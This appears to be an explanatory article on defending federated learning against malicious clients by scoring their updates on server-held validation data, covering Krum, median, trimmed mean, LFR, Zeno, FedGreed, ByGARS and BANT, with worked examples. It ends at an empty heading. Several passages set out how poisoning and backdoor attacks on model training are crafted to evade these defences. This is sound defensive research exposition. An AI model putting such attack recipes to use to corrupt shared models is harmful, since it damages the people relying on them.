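# Scoring federated client updates against server-held validation data

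## Why would a server check clients' updates against data of its own?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many different owners. A central server holds the model, while phones, hospitals or banks hold the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. Text typed on phones is excellent for training a model to predict the next word, but it includes private messages and passwords, which few people want in a data centre. So each phone trains the model on its own text and sends the server only the resulting change to the model. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, Google has since used the technique in its Gboard keyboard, Apple to personalise Siri, and WeBank to rate the credit of small firms.

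In federated learning, the server never sees the data behind a client's update, so it cannot check directly whether the client trained honestly, trained on falsified data or made the numbers up. One family of defences gives the server a small clean dataset of its own to test incoming updates.

### One round of training

Each of the n participants is called a client, and client i holds the dataset Dᵢ. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written w. Training adjusts w to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of examples. Each round has three steps.

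1. The server sends the current global model w to all clients, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each client improves w on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the parameters a little the opposite way, and may repeat this many times. It ends with a local model wᵢ and sends the server the difference gᵢ = wᵢ − w. That difference is the client's update.
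3. The server combines the updates into a single vector g and moves the global model: w ← w + αg, where α is a step size.

The simplest way to carry out the third step is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed. The server averages the clients' updates, weighting each client by its share of the data, g = Σᵢ (|Dᵢ|/N) gᵢ, where N is the total number of examples. A client with 400 examples counts twice as much as a client with 200. Because clients did more work between reports, training needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than ordinary synchronised gradient descent.

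Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example comes independently from the same source. Client data usually aren't IID. One person's messages reflect that person's language, friends and habits, so they are a poor sample of what everyone types, and some people type far more than others. In the non-IID case, as McMahan and colleagues define it, the loss on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss over all clients. Researchers usually simulate this by dividing a standard dataset unevenly among clients. In one common scheme for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, an image of a 5 goes to the "fives" group of clients with probability 0.5 and to each of the nine other groups with probability of about 0.056. About half of the images held by a client in the fives group are then fives, so its honest update will look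 quite different from that of a client whose images are mostly ones.

### What a malicious client can do

A malicious client may be a genuine device that an attacker has taken over or a fake one that the attacker has enrolled. It can send anything and collude with other clients. Much of the literature calls such clients "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way.

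A malicious client can falsify its training examples, for instance by relabelling every digit l as 9 − l, and then train as usual (data poisoning), or it can write the update itself (model poisoning). Model poisoning is far stronger. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) ran a graphics processor for ten days to produce 240 optimised poisoned images for a small MNIST task. Spreading these over 20 malicious clients out of 100 raised the error rate under plain averaging from 0.10 to 0.15. The error rate reached 0.54 when the same 20 clients sent crafted updates, even though the attacker could not see what the honest clients were sending.

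Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack makes the model worse on all inputs. A backdoor changes the model's answer only on inputs that the attacker chooses, such as images with a small trigger pattern in the corner. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor of this kind in an MNIST model trained with FedAvg. The model then gave the attacker's chosen answer on every image with the trigger, an attack success rate of 1.00. Its error rate on ordinary images was 0.02, slightly lower than without any attack, so overall accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

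Plain averaging offers no protection, because a single malicious client can set the average to any value it likes. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in one line. Suppose the server computes Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ with any fixed non-zero weights λᵢ, and the attacker wants the result to be U. The malicious client, number n, sends

gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ

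and the sum comes out as exactly U. Take ten clients with equal weights and a single parameter. Nine honest clients send +1, and the attacker wants −5, so it sends −59; the mean is (9 − 59)/10 = −5. This exact trick requires knowledge of the other updates. An attacker without it can simply make its own update enormous, and Cao and colleagues did roughly that for their backdoor: each malicious client multiplied its update by the number of clients before sending it.

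### Comparing clients with one another

An update of −59 stands out among updates of +1, and the first generation of defences relied on this. They look for outliers using only the updates themselves.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in the same 2017 paper, selects a single client's update as the global update. The server scores each update gᵢ by adding up the squared distances ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² to the n − f − 2 updates closest to it, where f is the largest number of malicious clients the server expects, and selects the update with the lowest score. The score covers only near neighbours because otherwise one malicious client could shift the centre of all the updates by sending a distant vector, and a second could get its own update selected by placing it at the new centre. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so slightly less than half the clients can be malicious, and assumes that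 honest updates are IID. Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust and tightened the known bounds for Krum.

The coordinate-wise median combines client updates by taking the median of each parameter separately. If five clients propose 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 50 for some parameter, the mean is 10.16 and the median is 0.2. The server's combined update need not match any client's update. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the rule in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assuming that all clients' data come from one distribution and that malicious clients are a minority.

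Trimmed mean, from the same paper, is a compromise between the two averages. For each parameter, the server drops a set number of the largest values and the same number of the smallest, then averages the rest. With one value dropped from each end, the five proposals above average about 0.23. The number dropped from each end must be at least the number of malicious clients, so this rule too tolerates only a minority. Yin and colleagues showed that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, the error in the learned parameters is at most a/√s + 1/√(ns), where a is the malicious fraction and s is the number of examples per client. The first term is the error due to the attackers, and the second is ordinary sampling error. For strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, no algorithm in this setting can do better.

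Despite these guarantees, the rules fail in practice with far fewer attackers than the theorems allow. Cao and colleagues tested Krum in 2020 on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The data was IID, and they gave Krum the true number of attackers. An attack designed for Krum raised its test error from 0.10 to 0.90, the same as random guessing among ten digits.

The attack, from Fang and colleagues, exploits Krum's selection rule. The attacker works out which way each parameter would move in the current round if nobody interfered, and records the directions as a vector s of +1s and −1s. One malicious client then submits the model w − λs, which is shifted the wrong way in every parameter. The other 19 malicious clients submit near-copies, so 19 of the 78 distances in its Krum score are almost zero. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum picks the bad model, then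 does the same next round, so that small shifts in the wrong direction accumulate.

Krum's theorem does not contradict this result, because its conditions are demanding. Besides 2f + 2 < n, the proof by Blanchard and colleagues requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f, to be smaller than the gradient's length. For 100 clients with 20 malicious, the factor is about 36. Honest updates would therefore typically have to be within about 3 per cent of the gradient's length from the true gradient, which is unlikely when each client works from a batch of 32 images. The bounds of Yin and colleagues leave constants unspecified, and as Fang and colleagues point out, a constant can decide whether a model is usable.

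The median and trimmed mean held up better in the same 2020 tests, but only while the data were IID. An attack designed for them raised the error of both from 0.06 to 0.13. With the uneven split described above, the same attack raised the error to 0.23 for the trimmed mean and 0.43 for the median. When honest updates differ widely, a malicious update can also differ more without standing out. *SpectralKrum* (2025) gives a geometric explanation for the failures. If honest clients form several clusters, Krum may select a malicious update placed between them as the consensus. The median and trimmed mean do not account for how parameters vary together, so an attacker can shift each parameter by an unremarkable amount and produce a large total displacement. In a model with a million parameters, a shift of 0.001 in each adds up to a vector of length 1.

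Later results are no better. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. On MNIST, two of the three most effective attacks kept malicious updates within the spread of the honest ones. On CIFAR-10, a harder image set, cruder methods such as random noise did more damage. Results on backdoors have worsened. In the 2020 experiments, Krum kept the success rate of the scaled backdoor at 0.07 or below, as expected when the malicious update is a hundred times too long. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) reports experiments in which Krum and a refinement of it, Bulyan, failed to reduce the success rate of targeted attacks even on IID data, and did worse on non-IID data.

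### An outside standard

Krum, the median and trimmed mean judge each update by comparing it with the others, some of which the attacker has written. Better geometry alone will not fix this weakness. Once most clients are malicious, any such rule must fail, because the malicious updates are then the norm. Cao and colleagues say these rules lack a root of trust, since any client could be malicious from the server's perspective.

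A root dataset is meant to give the server a standard for judging client updates. It is a small set of clean examples for the same task, perhaps a hundred, that the server holds itself. (Papers also call it validation, auxiliary or trial data.) The server can test whether each update helps on these examples. The standard stays the same no matter how many clients an attacker controls, and it still works when updates arrive one at a time and there are no others to compare them with.

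A hundred clean examples are too few for the server to train a good model without the clients. When Cao and colleagues trained an MNIST model on the server's examples alone, its error rate was 0.21, compared with 0.05 when they used the same examples to weigh the clients' updates. Recognising a bad update evidently takes much less data than learning the task.

Some researchers doubt that a server can or should hold validation data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, grant that root-dataset methods are more accurate and need no honest majority, but consider the data hard to obtain under privacy rules. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that a server can hardly know how its clients' data are distributed, and that holding such data may itself breach the privacy that federated learning is meant to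 provide. They prefer to improve existing rules. In their method, the server adds copies of one carefully chosen client update to the pool, which makes the pool more uniform, and then applies the median or trimmed mean. This still assumes that most clients are honest. The two sides therefore disagree about whether it is safer to assume an honest majority or a representative clean sample, and the answer will differ between a keyboard maker with millions of anonymous phones and a consortium of ten known companies.

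Methods that use a root dataset differ mainly in what the server measures and how it uses the measurement. In their 2019 attack paper, Fang and colleagues tried two ways of rejecting updates, one based on the error rate (the share of wrong answers) and one on the loss. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's *Zeno* (2018) uses the loss to rank updates, and their *Zeno++* (2019) extends the idea to updates that arrive one at a time. In FLTrust, the server trains on the root dataset as if it were a client and compares the direction of its own update with the directions of the clients' updates.

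| Method | What the server measures | What it does with the result | Must it assume a limit on malicious clients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate-based rejection (Fang and colleagues) | Error: how much including the update raises the error rate | Rejects the worst updates | Yes |
| Loss-based rejection (Fang and colleagues) | Loss: how much including the update raises the loss | Rejects the worst updates | Yes |
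| Zeno (Xie and colleagues) | Loss: how far the update lowers it, minus a penalty for the update's size | Ranks the updates and averages the best | Yes |
| Zeno++ (Xie and colleagues) | Loss: the same score, estimated from the update's direction | Accepts or rejects each update against a fixed threshold | No |
| FLTrust (Cao and colleagues) | Direction: the angle between the update and the server's own | Weights each update, with zero for those that point the opposite way | No |

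A server that drops a fixed number of updates every round discards honest ones when it overestimates the number of attackers, and may let malicious ones through when it underestimates that number.

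## Does it work to drop the updates that raise the server's validation error?

Fang and colleagues adapted their two rejection rules from defences for ordinary machine learning, where all the training data are in one place and an attacker may have added bad examples. The older defence comes from spam filtering. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from a user's mail which words suggest spam, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). Their attack emails contained an entire English dictionary. The user would correctly label these emails as spam and retrain the filter on them. The filter would then treat ordinary words as signs of spam and hide legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the filter useless.

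The Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) defence tests each new email before the filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from existing mail, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new email, and compares their mistakes on the 50. After five such draws, the defender discards the email if on average it made the filter clearly worse. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple threshold separated the two groups perfectly.

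RONI failed against a narrower attack. For example, a contractor could get a rival's bid filtered as spam by sending spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. RONI would miss the damage because none of its 50 test messages resembles the bid. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) points out that a test that examines examples one at a time may also miss poisoned examples that do little harm individually but cause mistakes in combination.

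The other ancestor, TRIM, uses no held-out examples. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues designed it in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) for linear regression, which predicts a number such as a drug dose. Suppose an attacker has added 200 bad points to 1,000 good ones, and the defender knows how many were added. TRIM fits a model to a random 1,000 of the 1,200 points, measures how far each point lies from the model's prediction, keeps the 1,000 closest, refits, and repeats until the fit stops improving. On health, loan and housing data, its error stayed within about 1 per cent of that of a model trained on clean data, and in the best case was 71 times lower than RONI's.

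The problem is the figure of 200. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) reports tests in which the defender supplied estimates of the poisoned share between 0 and 10 per cent. When the estimate was too low, poisoned points stayed in the data, and when it was too high, good points were removed. Both mistakes raised the error on new data.

### Testing the model with and without each client

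The simplest way to use a root dataset is to test only the combined model, and either keep the best one from the whole training run or go back a few rounds when the error jumps. Fang and colleagues tried keeping the best model with a neural network on MNIST, and let the server choose it by the true test error. Under their attack, the model trained with Krum still had an error of 0.69, compared with 0.10 without an attack. Going back a few rounds wouldn't help either, because the error doesn't jump during the attack. It keeps falling but settles at a higher level than it would without the attack.

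So they tested the clients separately. In each round the server does the following.

1. It combines all the updates with its usual rule, such as Krum or the trimmed mean, and obtains model A.
2. It leaves out client i, combines the rest in the same way, and obtains model B.
3. It tests both models on the root dataset. Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) computes the difference in error rate, E_A − E_B. Loss-based rejection (LFR) computes the difference in loss, L_A − L_B. A positive difference means that including client i made the model worse.
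4. Once it has a difference for every client, it drops the c clients with the largest ones, where c is the assumed maximum number of malicious clients, and combines the remaining updates.

A third variant, Union, drops every client that either ERR or LFR would drop, which can be from c to 2c clients. LFR compares models with and without a contribution, as RONI does, and uses the loss, as TRIM does. Like TRIM, it takes the number of contributions to discard as an input.

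The experiment trained a logistic regression model with 7,850 parameters on MNIST, using 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The clients' data had the uneven split described earlier. The root dataset was 100 images drawn at random from the test set. The attacker saw only the data of the 20 clients it controlled. The table gives the final error rates, averaged over 50 runs.

| Server's rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no rejection | ERR | LFR | Union |
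|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

LFR fully cancelled the attack designed for the trimmed mean, whether the server used the trimmed mean or the median. Against the attack designed for Krum, a server using Krum still misclassified nearly half of all digits even with the best defence. When the server used the trimmed mean or the median, every kind of rejection made this attack more damaging than no rejection did.

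### Why the loss beats the error rate

With 100 test images, the error rate can change only in steps of 0.01, and a single client rarely has enough influence to cause one. Under plain averaging, adding client i to the other 99 moves the model by one hundredth of the distance between that client's update and the average of the others. The trimmed mean and the median limit individual influence further. For most clients, models A and B therefore give the same answers on all 100 images and the difference in error is zero, so the server has to choose the 20 clients to drop from many that are tied. If it picks at random, it drops 4 malicious and 16 honest clients on average, which leaves 16 malicious clients among 80, still 20 per cent.

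The loss changes even when the model's answers don't. For example, if the probability the model gives to the correct digit falls from 0.60 to 0.59 on one of 100 images, the error rate stays the same but the average loss rises by about 0.00017, which is enough to rank clients.

The way the attack on the trimmed mean works may explain why this order was so accurate. For each parameter, the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation from the clients it controls, then has every malicious client send a value three to four standard deviations from the mean, on the wrong side. The trimmed mean discards those 20 extreme values, but it also discards the 20 honest values at the opposite end, so the average of the rest leans the wrong way. If the server leaves out one malicious client, the trimming removes one more honest value from the wrong side, and the average moves back a little. This happens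 for most of the 7,850 parameters, and the small corrections add up to a lower loss. Leaving out an honest client moves some parameters one way and some the other, so it does not lower the loss as consistently.

### Why Krum defeats the test

Krum outputs a single client's update. If the server leaves out one of the 99 clients that Krum did not select, Krum usually selects the same update as before, so models A and B are identical and the difference is zero on any measure. In the attack on Krum, the selected malicious update has 19 near-copies, so if the server leaves out the selected client, Krum will probably select one of the copies. Model B is then almost the same as model A, and the client doing the damage appears harmless. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* identifies this weakness in RONI, where removing one colluding client has little effect while the others remain.

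LFR still reduced the error from 0.72 to 0.58. This may be because dropping 20 clients with nearly tied scores removes some of the copies by chance, and Krum is less likely to select an update with fewer close neighbours. Union can drop up to 40 clients, which would fit its lower error of 0.48.

### Why rejection can do harm

Fang and colleagues attribute the cases where dropping updates did worse than no defence to the removal of honest clients. For example, if all 20 dropped clients are honest, the malicious share rises from 20 in 100 to 20 in 80, or 25 per cent, and the same can happen again in the next round.

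Honest clients are easy to mistake for malicious ones when their data are uneven. A client whose data are mostly fives pushes the model towards answering "five", which can make it misclassify one or two more of the 100 test images. The 20 malicious updates in the Krum attack are nearly identical, so removing any one of them changes the error little while the others remain. The same happens when Krum is the aggregation rule. The attack designed for Krum did only modest damage to the trimmed mean and the median (0.15 and 0.17), so rejecting updates had little damage to undo, and the loss of honest updates may have outweighed any gain.

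Without an attack, none of the three variants changed the final error, even though the server discarded at least 20 honest clients in every round. This result comes from one static dataset in which every digit was common. Fang and colleagues warn that rejecting updates slows the model's adaptation to new data. If one hospital is the first to see a new disease, its update will differ from the rest and may not improve performance on a root dataset that contains no such cases.

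The assumption that the server knows c is also stronger than it looks. Servers often train with a random selection of clients, so the number of malicious ones varies from round to round. If a server picks 10 clients from 100, and 20 of the 100 are malicious, it will get 2 malicious clients per round on average. No fixed c suits every round, because the server will get exactly 2 in only about a third of rounds, none in about a tenth, and 4 or more in about another tenth.

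The experiment favoured the defence in two other ways. The root images came from the same distribution as the test data, so they were as representative as 100 images can be. The attacker also planned for the aggregation rule but not for the rejection step. An attacker who expected LFR could try to keep each malicious client's effect on the loss below that of the most unusual honest clients. LFR's success with the trimmed mean is therefore little evidence that it would work against an attacker who knows the defence.

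### Scoring clients without leaving them out

Newer loss-based defences do not compare the error with and without a client. In *FedGreed* (2025), the server measures the loss of each client's update separately, then measures the loss of partial combinations as it aggregates the updates. Scoring an update by itself prevents 99 others from diluting its effect, and prevents copies of a malicious update from masking its effect. Zeno's descent score also evaluates each update by itself.

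*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) describes a server that groups clients by their loss on its own data, so it doesn't need to know c. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67.0 per cent without an attack, 64.9 per cent when the malicious clients trained on falsified labels, 65.5 per cent when they reversed the sign of their updates, and 64.9 per cent when they sent random noise. On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 98 per cent throughout, while the median reached at most 41 per cent under the same attacks.

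These figures are much better than LFR's, but the attacks were also much cruder. Reversed signs and random noise produce updates that perform plainly badly on any sensible test set, and the malicious clients made no effort to keep their loss low. Fang and colleagues tested the defence harder in that respect, because they designed their malicious updates to pass for honest ones.

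## How can a server score an update by how much it lowers the loss?

Zeno tests an update by applying it to the model and measuring the loss before and after. Xie and colleagues designed it for a simple kind of distributed training in which each client computes one gradient on one batch of data and sends it to the server. An update u is therefore a gradient, and the server applies it by setting x ← x − γu, where x is the model's parameters and γ is the step size.

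A round with m clients has four steps.

1. The server sends out x and waits until every update has arrived.
2. It draws a small random batch from the root dataset. Write f_r(x) for the model's average loss on that batch.
3. It gives each update a descent score: Score(u) = f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖². The first two terms measure how far the step lowers the loss. The last is a penalty for the update's size, with a small constant ρ.
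4. It sorts the updates by score, drops the b lowest, and moves the model by the average of the other m − b.

For example, if a model has only two parameters, currently x = (3, 4), and the server's loss is ½‖x‖², then the loss is 12.5 and its gradient is (3, 4). With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, five clients' updates score as follows.

| Update | Description | Loss after the step | Fall in loss | Size penalty | Score |
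|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | The exact gradient | 10.125 | 2.375 | 0.0125 | 2.36 |
| (0, 5) | Roughly the right direction | 10.625 | 1.875 | 0.0125 | 1.86 |
| (4, −3) | At right angles to the gradient | 12.625 | −0.125 | 0.0125 | −0.14 |
| (−3, −4) | The gradient with its sign reversed | 15.125 | −2.625 | 0.0125 | −2.64 |
| (300, 400) | The gradient multiplied by 100 | 1,012.5 | −1,000 | 125 | −1,125 |

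With b = 2, the server drops the last two updates and averages the first three, which gives (2.33, 2) and lowers the loss to 11.05. Averaging all five would give (60.8, 80.4), a step so long that the model overshoots the minimum and the loss rises to 12.90.

The last update has the worst score even though its direction is perfect, because Zeno tests the whole step, including its size. The third update could come from an honest client with an unlucky batch or from an attacker. The server doesn't need to know which, because the step raises the loss by only 0.125.

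### Why the server draws the batch last

The server draws a new batch each round, after the updates have arrived, so that an attacker cannot tailor its update to the examples in the batch. If an attacker knew that the batch would be four CIFAR-10 images, a cat, a ship and two frogs, it could send an update that improves the model on those images but ruins it on trucks, and the update would score well. The attacker may still know the loss on the data in general.

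This protection is only statistical. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a batch of four contains no truck in about 66 per cent of rounds (0.9⁴). An update that damages only truck recognition is not penalised in those rounds.

### What the size penalty does

The penalty doesn't change the ranking in the example, because the loss alone puts (300, 400) last. It matters for changes that don't affect the loss on the batch. For example, the model might have a third parameter that it uses only to recognise trucks, when the batch has none. The update (3, 4, 300) then lowers the loss by 2.375, as much as the honest (3, 4) does, but its penalty is 45, so its score is −42.6. With ρ this small, though, the penalty only loosely limits such changes. The update (3, 4, 70) scores −0.09 and still ranks above (4, −3), although its third component is 14 times as long as the honest update.

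A second reason for the penalty is that the server tests each update alone but applies the average of several. If the loss is convex, the loss at the average of several points is never higher than the average of their losses, so averaging is safe. Neural network losses are not convex, so steps that each lower the loss can raise it when averaged, and the risk grows with the length of the steps. In theory, the further the loss is from convex, the larger ρ needs to be. But Xie and colleagues warn that a large ρ makes the score less sensitive to the fall in loss, which could let harmful updates through, and they recommend a small value in practice.

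### Why one honest client is enough

Unlike Krum and the median, Zeno does not require an honest majority. Suppose q of the m clients are malicious and the server drops the b lowest-scoring updates, with b at least q. The server then keeps no more updates than there are honest clients. The kth-highest score overall is at least as high as the kth-highest honest score, because a malicious update can displace an honest one only by scoring at least as high. Each update the server keeps therefore scores at least as high on the validation batch as a corresponding honest one. With 19 malicious clients out of 20, for example, a server that keeps only the best update takes a step that scores at least as high as the honest client's.

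The server still has to guess b, and its guess must be at least q. The example shows the effect of each choice.

| b | Average of the remaining updates | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (60.8, 80.4) | 12.90 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 12.01 |
| 2 | (2.33, 2) | 11.05 |
| 3 | (1.5, 4.5) | 10.36 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | 10.13 |

Dropping more clients always helps in this example only because one client sent the exact gradient. Real gradients come from small batches and contain random error, which averaging reduces. Setting b too high loses some of that benefit.

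### Zeno on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and averaged ten runs of each experiment. Clients computed gradients on batches of 100 images, and the server scored those gradients on batches of 4. They compared Zeno with plain averaging, the median and Krum. With no faulty clients and b = 4, Zeno trained the network as fast as plain averaging did.

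In the first attack, faulty clients trained on labels changed from l to 9 − l. With 8 faulty clients, Zeno did about as well as Krum. With 12, more than half of the clients, it did much better than all three alternatives, though training was slower than without an attack.

In the second attack, the faulty clients all sent the same sign-reversed gradient, taken from one of them. With 12 faulty clients, Zeno was the only method that did not diverge. Plain averaging did surprisingly well with 8, because 12 correct gradients and 8 reversed ones average to (12 − 8)/20, or 0.2 times the true gradient. The model still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. With 12 faulty clients the factor is −0.2, so the model moves in the direction that increases the loss.

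For a harder test, Xie and colleagues repeated the label attack after giving each client a different part of the training data, which made honest gradients differ more. Zeno still made reasonable progress, while the other methods, especially Krum, did much worse. However, the server could draw its batches from the entire training set. This is realistic in volunteer computing, where a coordinator owns the data and distributes the work, but not for a group of hospitals that do not share their records.

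Even a batch of one validation image per round worked when 8 clients flipped labels, and larger batches helped only a little. However, none of these attacks was designed to score well.

### Letting the losses set the cut-off

Two methods from 2025 keep the ranking by loss, without a size penalty, and remove the guess b.

In *FedGreed*, the server starts with the client model that has the lowest loss on the root dataset. It then averages in the next best model, keeps the result if the loss falls, and otherwise stops. In the five-update example, (3, 4) alone gives a loss of 10.13. Averaging in (0, 5) would raise it to 10.36, so the server stops at one client. The result is never worse on the server's data than the best single model, so one honest client is enough. If there might be no honest clients, the server can add a model trained on its own data to the list. In tests with up to 80 per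 cent malicious clients, the method beat Krum, the median and trimmed mean in most cases. But a server that stops after one or two clients makes little use of the other clients' data, and using that data is the purpose of federated learning.

The other method, from *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, splits the clients into two groups by 2-means clustering on their losses and averages the updates in the low-loss group. The server starts with the lowest and highest losses as the two centres. It assigns each client to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In the example, the losses are 10.1, 10.6, 12.6, 15.1 and 1,012.5. The first four form the low-loss group, so the average includes the reversed gradient (−3, −4), and the loss after the step is 12.01 instead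 of 11.05. An update with a very large loss can therefore cause the server to accept a less obviously harmful one. Colluding clients could exploit this, but the method's threat model assumes that malicious clients act independently.

### ByGARS: learning a weight for each client

Zeno drops some updates and weights the rest equally. *ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) instead multiplies each client's update by a reputation score q, which can be negative. A client that always sends the reversed gradient is as informative as an honest one, because the server can use a negative score to reverse it again.

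Every client starts with a reputation of zero. In each round, the server does the following.

1. It takes a trial step using the current reputations, w′ = w − γ Σᵢ qᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is client i's update.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss at w′ on its own data.
3. It changes each client's reputation in proportion to the inner product of the client's update and the server's gradient. The inner product is positive if the two point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposite directions.
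4. It repeats these steps a few times (three in the experiments) and then takes the real step with the final reputations.

A faster version, ByGARS++, skips the trial steps. The server computes the gradient once, at the current model, and blends each inner product into the client's old reputation. The server can do this while the clients compute their next updates.

Suppose the server scales every update in the earlier example to length 1, as in the ByGARS experiments. The inner products with the server's own gradient, also scaled, are 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and 1. With these numbers as weights, the combined step would point along (1.8, 3.2), within 8 degrees of the true gradient. The two updates that Zeno dropped, the reversed one and the huge one, both contribute to this step. Scaling is essential because without it, the inner product would be 2,500 for (300, 400) and only 25 for the honest (3,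 4).

Regatti and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 8 clients and 250 examples on the server. The benchmark averaged the gradients of the honest clients and the server, which is the best a method can do if it only filters out attackers. On CIFAR-10, with all 8 clients sending reversed gradients, both versions matched the accuracy of training without an attack. The benchmark, left with only the server's 250 examples, did much worse. Both versions also stayed accurate under mixtures of attacks, including one in which seven of the eight clients used five different attacks between them.

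Reversed gradients are a special case, however, because they still contain all the information in the honest ones. "A Little Is Enough" is an attack that shifts the average of the honest updates by an amount small enough to pass as normal variation. With 3 attackers out of 8, ByGARS withstood this attack, but ByGARS++ lost some accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 4 attackers, ByGARS lost some accuracy and ByGARS++ failed. The malicious updates still point roughly the same way as the server's gradient, so their inner products with it are positive. Regatti and colleagues found that ByGARS gave all clients almost equal reputations under this attack, which makes it little different from plain averaging.

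ByGARS++ also multiplies each new update by the client's reputation from earlier rounds, so it works only if attackers behave consistently, as its analysis assumes. A client could send reversed gradients until its reputation was well below zero, then send honest ones, and the server would subtract them from the model.

### BANT: weighting clients by the fall in loss

In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) use Zeno's measure, the fall in loss, to set weights instead of a cut-off. They call the method BANT, for "Byzantine antidote", and published a revised version, *Bant*, at the AAAI conference in 2026. They also report an error in Zeno's convergence proof.

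All n clients start with the weight 1/n. In each round, the server does the following.

1. It computes the fall in loss for each update on its root dataset, θᵢ = f(x) − f(x − γgᵢ).
2. It replaces negative values with zero and divides each result by their total, which gives each client a share of the round's improvement.
3. It blends the share with the client's old weight: ωᵢ ← (1 − β)ωᵢ + β × shareᵢ. The experiments used β = 0.5. If no update lowers the loss, every client's share is 1/n.
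4. It moves the model by the weighted sum of the updates, leaving out every update that did not lower the loss this round.

In the five-update example, the first two clients' updates lower the loss by 2.375 and 1.875, and the other three raise it. The first two clients' shares are 0.56 and 0.44, and blending these with the starting weight of 0.2 gives weights of 0.38 and 0.32. The other three clients keep a weight of 0.1 each, but the server ignores their updates in this round. The new loss is 10.97, slightly lower than Zeno's 11.05 with b = 2, even though the server did not guess the number of attackers.

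The blending in step 3 protects honest clients, because an honest gradient from a small batch sometimes raises the loss, and without memory the client's weight would drop to zero. The same memory would let a client that has built up a high weight keep much of it while attacking, so step 4 excludes any update that fails the current round's test. An update that lowers the loss only slightly still passes, and the client's old weight then counts toward its new one.

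BANT also has no size penalty. The update (3, 4, 300), whose third part doesn't affect the loss on the server's data, would get the same weight as the honest update (3, 4). With 500 server examples instead of 4, fewer parameters have no effect on the loss, but the experiments did not include this kind of attack.

### AutoBANT and SimBANT

Instead of using a formula for the weights, AutoBANT searches for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that give the combined step the lowest loss on the root dataset. The search uses mirror descent, an iterative method suited to weights with a fixed total.

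In the example, a weight of 1/11 on the update (300, 400) and 10/11 on (3, 4) gives a combined update of exactly (30, 40). Multiplied by the step size of 0.1, this takes the model straight to the minimum, where the loss is zero. The update with the worst Zeno score is therefore the most useful. In the example, the server's loss is the loss that training is meant to minimise. With a small root dataset the two losses differ, and such a thorough search for weights can overfit the server's few examples.

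In the experiments, BANT worked with root datasets of 100 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but AutoBANT failed completely with 100 and was unstable up to 200. More search steps did not always help. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, accuracy rose from 0.57 with 15 search steps per round to 0.83 with 60, then fell to 0.72 with 75. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute the fall to weights that concentrated on a single client.

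A third variant, SimBANT, weights clients by how closely their updated models' predictions on the root dataset match a reference. In the heart-recording experiments described below, the reference was a model that the server had trained further on its own data. On CIFAR-10, it was the correct labels.

### BANT on images and heart recordings

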